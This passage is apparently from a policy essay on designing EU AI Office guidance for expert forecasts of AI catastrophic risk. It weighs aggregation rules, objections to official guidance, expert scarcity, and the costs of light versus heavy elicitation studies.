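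If the guidance didn't specify who answers, a company could send the question to its safety team in January and its lawyers in July, and the answer might move by a year even though no one at the company had changed their mind. Having three staff members answer separately also gives some idea of how much a company's own staff disagree. They still have a stake in the answer, so outsiders are included too.

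The aggregation rule matters most when someone answers "later". Suppose five providers' medians are June 2027, September 2027, March 2028, December 2028 and "later". The median is March 2028. An analyst who wanted an average would have to drop the fifth answer or assign it a date. Dropping it gives January 2028, and treating it as December 2030 gives August 2028, so an analyst who had already seen the answers could move the result by seven months.

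Even a well-written version of this question only produces a forecast of when the capability will arrive. The AI Office should probably ask people who study criminals, rather than AI developers, how much damage attackers would do with such a model.

### Objections to issuing guidance

Guidance could freeze a method that is still immature. This is a serious problem if the method is binding and a smaller one if companies can depart from it, though a company may still decide that explaining a departure is more trouble than it is worth. The Commission already warns companies outside the Code that they may get more requests for information, and a provider with an unusual elicitation method could reasonably expect the same. The Code's review timetable is also too slow for this subject. The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, and at METR's latest growth rate, time horizons would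 increase about a hundredfold in two years. Separate guidance could change faster. A reporting standard is least likely to freeze a method, since people will want to know what the experts were asked whatever method becomes popular.

Another worry is that an official procedure would lend authority to guesses. If the AI Office published a pooled median of 4% for some disaster, journalists would report that the EU had put the risk at 4%, and few readers would look at the range. As Jackson and colleagues point out, nobody can fully validate a model of catastrophic risk without observing the outcomes it is meant to help avoid.

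Guidance can limit the damage by forbidding a single headline figure and by letting a panel report that it has no basis for an estimate narrower than, say, 0.01% to 10%. Companies already rate these risks as "low" or "very low" and release models partly on that basis, so the alternative also relies on guesses. Still, the objection is partly right, because some readers will trust a number more if a regulator collected it, however careful the wording.

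Guidance could also give developers a procedural defence. After a disaster, a company could point out that it had convened the right panel, asked the right question and used the approved median. The European Commission's Code partly addresses this, because following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. But following it still offers some protection in practice, because the Commission has said that for signatories it will focus on whether they follow the Code.

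Some protection may still be worth offering. Reactor owners could hope for an easier licensing review, and if AI developers get nothing for running an honest elicitation, most of them won't run one. If a company follows the guidance, the sensible compromise is to let it claim only that it produced its estimate properly. It would still have to defend its decision to release a model at that level of risk.

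Publishing a forecast of a company's own next model may reveal something about its plans to rivals, which is a good reason to ask about models from any developer, as the drafted question does. Publishing a detailed risk model may be more dangerous, because it shows which stage has the lowest estimated chance of success, and that is where an attacker most needs help. Guidance could have organisers publish the overall result and the method but send the stage-by-stage estimates only to the regulator. Outsiders would then be less able to check the work, so someone independent should see the full version.

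The objection about experts' time is the hardest to answer with better drafting. Jackson and colleagues report that meaningful estimates depend on people who understand both the state of AI and a field such as virology, and that such people are especially rare. SaferAI had to approach 43 cybersecurity experts to get nine. If the AI Office required a panel of nine for each of the 20 to 60 forecasts it might hold, providers would have to fill 180 to 540 places, which would take 860 to 2,580 invitations at SaferAI's rate. Most of these would go to the same few specialists, who would spend time on questionnaires instead of testing models.

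A shared panel for each of the Code's four main risks would need only 36 people. This is the best argument for the AI Office's pooled approach over requiring every company to run its own study.

### Light and heavy studies

The proposed pooled forecasts would be a small study. If 15 providers each had three people spend an hour on each of four questions, a round would take 180 hours and, at €200 an hour, cost €36,000. Two rounds a year would cost €72,000, plus the AI Office's own work. The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so even reading the answers would be a noticeable burden, though it should be manageable.

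At the most demanding level, the earthquake specialists expected their most important studies to cost more than a million dollars. No AI elicitation has been done on that scale, but governments have paid similar amounts for other expert work on AI. A notice on Contracts Finder (2024) values a threat-modelling contract for the UK institute, lasting less than five months, at £298,000 to £600,000. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *International Resource* (2025) is an award notice for a £720,000 contract to recruit experts and deliver the 2025/2026 International AI Safety Report. The six EU lots average €1.5 million.

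These sums are small beside the decisions they might improve. Take the regulator who could delay a model, at a cost of $20 billion, to halve the chance of a $1 trillion disaster. If a light study puts that chance at 3%, the delay looks worth only $15 billion, so the regulator refuses it. If the true chance is 6%, the delay was worth $30 billion, and refusing it was a $10 billion mistake. A heavy study that costs $2 million is worth its cost if it has more than a 1-in-5,000 chance of preventing that mistake.

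The calculation holds only if a heavy study gets closer to the truth, which nobody has shown for AI catastrophe. It also leaves out the cost of waiting. If each week's delay to the release cost $100 million, a six-month study would cost $2.6 billion in delay alone, compared with $200 million for a two-week study. This is a strong reason not to start a heavy study when a model is ready for release.

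Heavy studies make more sense in advance, for conditional questions such as how much damage criminals would do with a model of a given ability. One heavy study could then serve every provider for about a year, with a light study to place each new model on the heavy study's scale. As with the graded levels for earthquake studies, most releases would not need their own panel. A release would need one only if the estimate fell close to the regulator's break-even point or the model went beyond what the heavy study covered.

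Under this arrangement, the reporting standard should be compulsory for both light and heavy studies, because it requires organisers to do little more than write down what they did. The AI Office could begin with a one-page template for the probabilities that providers already send it. Guidance on method could follow once a few rounds of pooled forecasts have shown which questions people misunderstand.
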